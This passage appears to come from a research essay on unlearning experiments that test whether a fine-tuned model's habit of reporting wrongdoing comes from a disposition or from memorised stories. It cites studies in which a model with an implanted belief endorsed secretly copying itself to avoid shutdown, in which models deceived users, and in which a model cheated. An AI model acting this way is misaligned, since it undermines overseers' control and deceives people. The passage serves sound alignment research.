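In the first row, we know that the deletion failed, so the behaviour's survival is not evidence for either explanation over the other, because both predict it equally well. Most of the test's evidential value comes from checking the removal, which is why a careful set of probes is worth the effort. The value of c has to be a judgement based on all the probes, because a low bound on the share of facts the model reveals does not give c directly.

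Better probes eventually stop helping. When complete removal is 50% likely, residual recall accounts for nine-tenths of the remaining doubt. When it is 95% likely, recall accounts for only about a third, and the rest comes from the 10% chance that the behaviour would survive without a disposition or recall. Surface mimicry could cause this, and 10% is too low if stock phrases about duty are enough to make the model report in most of the scenarios. Raising that chance to 40% reduces the probability of a disposition from 87% to 68%, even with complete removal 95% likely. At that point, the experimenter would learn more from scenarios that look nothing like the accounts than from another probe.

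If the behaviour disappears, the same figures, with complete removal 95% likely, lower the probability of a disposition to about 10%. But this assumes that a disposition would survive the deletion 90% of the time, and the results on damage give little reason for such confidence. If the chance is only 60%, survival is still fairly strong evidence of a disposition, raising the probability to 81%. Disappearance becomes much weaker evidence against one, leaving the probability at 32%.

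The even starting odds are also an assumption. If the tests on new and reversed scenarios have already made a disposition three times as likely as mere recall, survival raises the probability of a disposition to 84% when the chance of complete removal is 50%, and to 95% when that chance is 95%. An experimenter who uses the same scenarios to set the starting odds and to measure survival is partly counting the same evidence twice.

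### When only part of the behaviour survives

Suppose instead that reporting falls to 43% after the event deletion, halfway between the original 20% and the 66% after the control deletion. The model might report at that same rate in every kind of scenario. Or, if half the scenarios involve falsified records, it might report in 25% of those and 61% of the others. The second pattern would suggest that the event knowledge supported reporting in situations like Calder's, while a broader readiness to report remained elsewhere.

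Some evidence suggests that the second pattern is realistic. *Learning new facts can change LLM behaviour* describes the reverse experiment, which implanted a belief instead of deleting one. Fine-tuning on invented documents taught a model that some AI systems count as moral persons. In a scenario specifically about the welfare of AI models, the model argued for this belief and endorsed secretly copying itself to avoid being shut down. In scenarios that raised conflicts between people and AI less directly, it mostly behaved like the original model. Event knowledge might likewise strongly affect cases close to the dam story and barely affect the case of the bullied trainees.

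The experimenter can copy this design by teaching the original model the facts about Calder as short questions and answers, without the stories. If this raises reporting from 20% to 75%, the knowledge is enough to produce most of the behaviour. If reporting rises only to 25%, the model learned something from the stories that the facts do not contain, or training on the stories stored the facts in a form that is easier to use.

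Partial survival can also mean that the deletion stopped too early. The 42% of the rise in cheating that remained in GPT-OSS-20B might have disappeared with more training, or the method might have been unable to remove it. To distinguish these cases in the dam model, the experimenter can run the event and control deletions at several strengths and plot the difference in reporting against the event knowledge that remains. Suppose the difference grows to 23 points by the time the model answers 40% of the questions about the dam, then stays there as the score falls to the never-exposed level of 12%. The remaining behaviour then probably doesn't depend on the knowledge that this method removes. If the difference is still growing when the score reaches 12%, more of the behaviour may depend on knowledge that the questions don't test.

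### When general knowledge produces the behaviour

A model can lose everything it knew about Calder and still report because the accounts brought out a tendency it already had. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) suggests that fine-tuning can do this. The paper identifies a small set of directions in a model's activations before any fine-tuning on bad examples. Keeping the activations out of these directions during fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Adding the directions to a model without this fine-tuning made it misaligned in up to 45.4% of cases.

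The second result matters more here, because it shows that a behaviour can appear without any of the examples that normally bring it out. If reporting wrongdoing has a similar basis, the behaviour would survive the deletion of every fact about the dam. Epifano also describes a study of seven behaviours. For six of them, removing the training documents that seemed most responsible worked no better than removing random ones. The researchers suspected that the documents had elicited those behaviours rather than taught them.

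*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) found that a model's activations on the test questions, recorded before the narrow fine-tuning, could predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. This is a further sign that the starting model matters. An experimenter could try the same prediction on the dam model. If the original model's activations on the 400 scenarios predict which ones the fine-tuned model will report, the fine-tuned model is probably relying on distinctions that the original model already made.

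It is still unclear how much of this applies to fine-tuning in general. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes why narrow data have such broad effects as an open question and gives three competing explanations: a latent persona that fine-tuning strengthens, the intentions or context that the data imply, and properties of the training process.

If the behaviour survives because of such a pre-existing tendency, that is still evidence for a disposition, but the experimenter can claim less about the effect of the accounts. They may have made the tendency easier to trigger without teaching the model much that was new about when or why to report.

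A model can also reason its way to the right action from general knowledge during the test. Even the original model reports in 20% of scenarios, presumably because it works out that false bills are harmful and that someone should know. If the experimenter lets the model with the deleted knowledge reason at length but limits the original model to short answers, some of the apparent survival may come from the extra reasoning. Both models need the same prompts, length limit and number of attempts.

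### When damage removes the behaviour

If reporting falls to 20% after the event deletion, the experimenter should read the replies before interpreting the drop. When Li and colleagues applied gradient ascent and RMU to the rude model, its scores for the absence of rudeness rose to 73.7 and 75.0 out of 100. But the judge could assess only 19 of the 250 replies after gradient ascent and 3 after RMU, because the rest were too degraded. A dam model that writes nonsense would also report nobody, so the experimenter should count unusable replies separately from decisions not to report.

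Damage can also be too narrow for general benchmarks to detect. In the simpler version of Tang and Khanna's method, the models learned to ignore the context that contained the pressure. They almost stopped deceiving users and did as well as before on mathematics and general knowledge. But each kept only 2 of the 30 secrets it was instructed to keep, compared with 27 and 28 before training. One model's compliance with harmless instructions, such as a ban on commas, fell from 94.2% to 74.8%. PACT avoided most of this damage, and the models kept 28 and 25 secrets.

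A dam model could have the same problem if it learns to ignore details in workplace documents. The experimenter can check for this by asking factual questions about the scenarios, such as whether the clinic carried out the operations on its bills. If the model spots the false bills in 95% of cases but reports only 20% of them, it still understands the situation but responds differently. If it spots them in only 40%, much of the fall in reporting may come from poor comprehension. Other tasks can test related behaviour, such as keeping a patient's records confidential, refusing to sign a false statement, and following a company's reporting procedure when told to.

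Retraining is another way to investigate a lost behaviour. In Tang and Khanna's experiments, ten training steps restored deception much more readily than they created it on questions the original models had answered honestly. The experimenter can therefore train a copy of the dam model after the deletion on ten examples of people reporting wrongdoing that have nothing to do with dams or engineers, and give the original model the same training. If the copy returns to 75% on new scenarios while the original reaches only 35%, the deletion probably suppressed the behaviour without removing what produced it.

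That could still be either a disposition or event knowledge that the probes missed, since the new examples might have unblocked both. The experimenter should repeat the knowledge probes on the retrained copy. If it can again give the memo numbers and describe what Calder did, the first deletion left some of the event knowledge in place. If it reports 75% of the time but still answers questions about the dam no better than a never-exposed model with the same training, a suppressed disposition is the better explanation.
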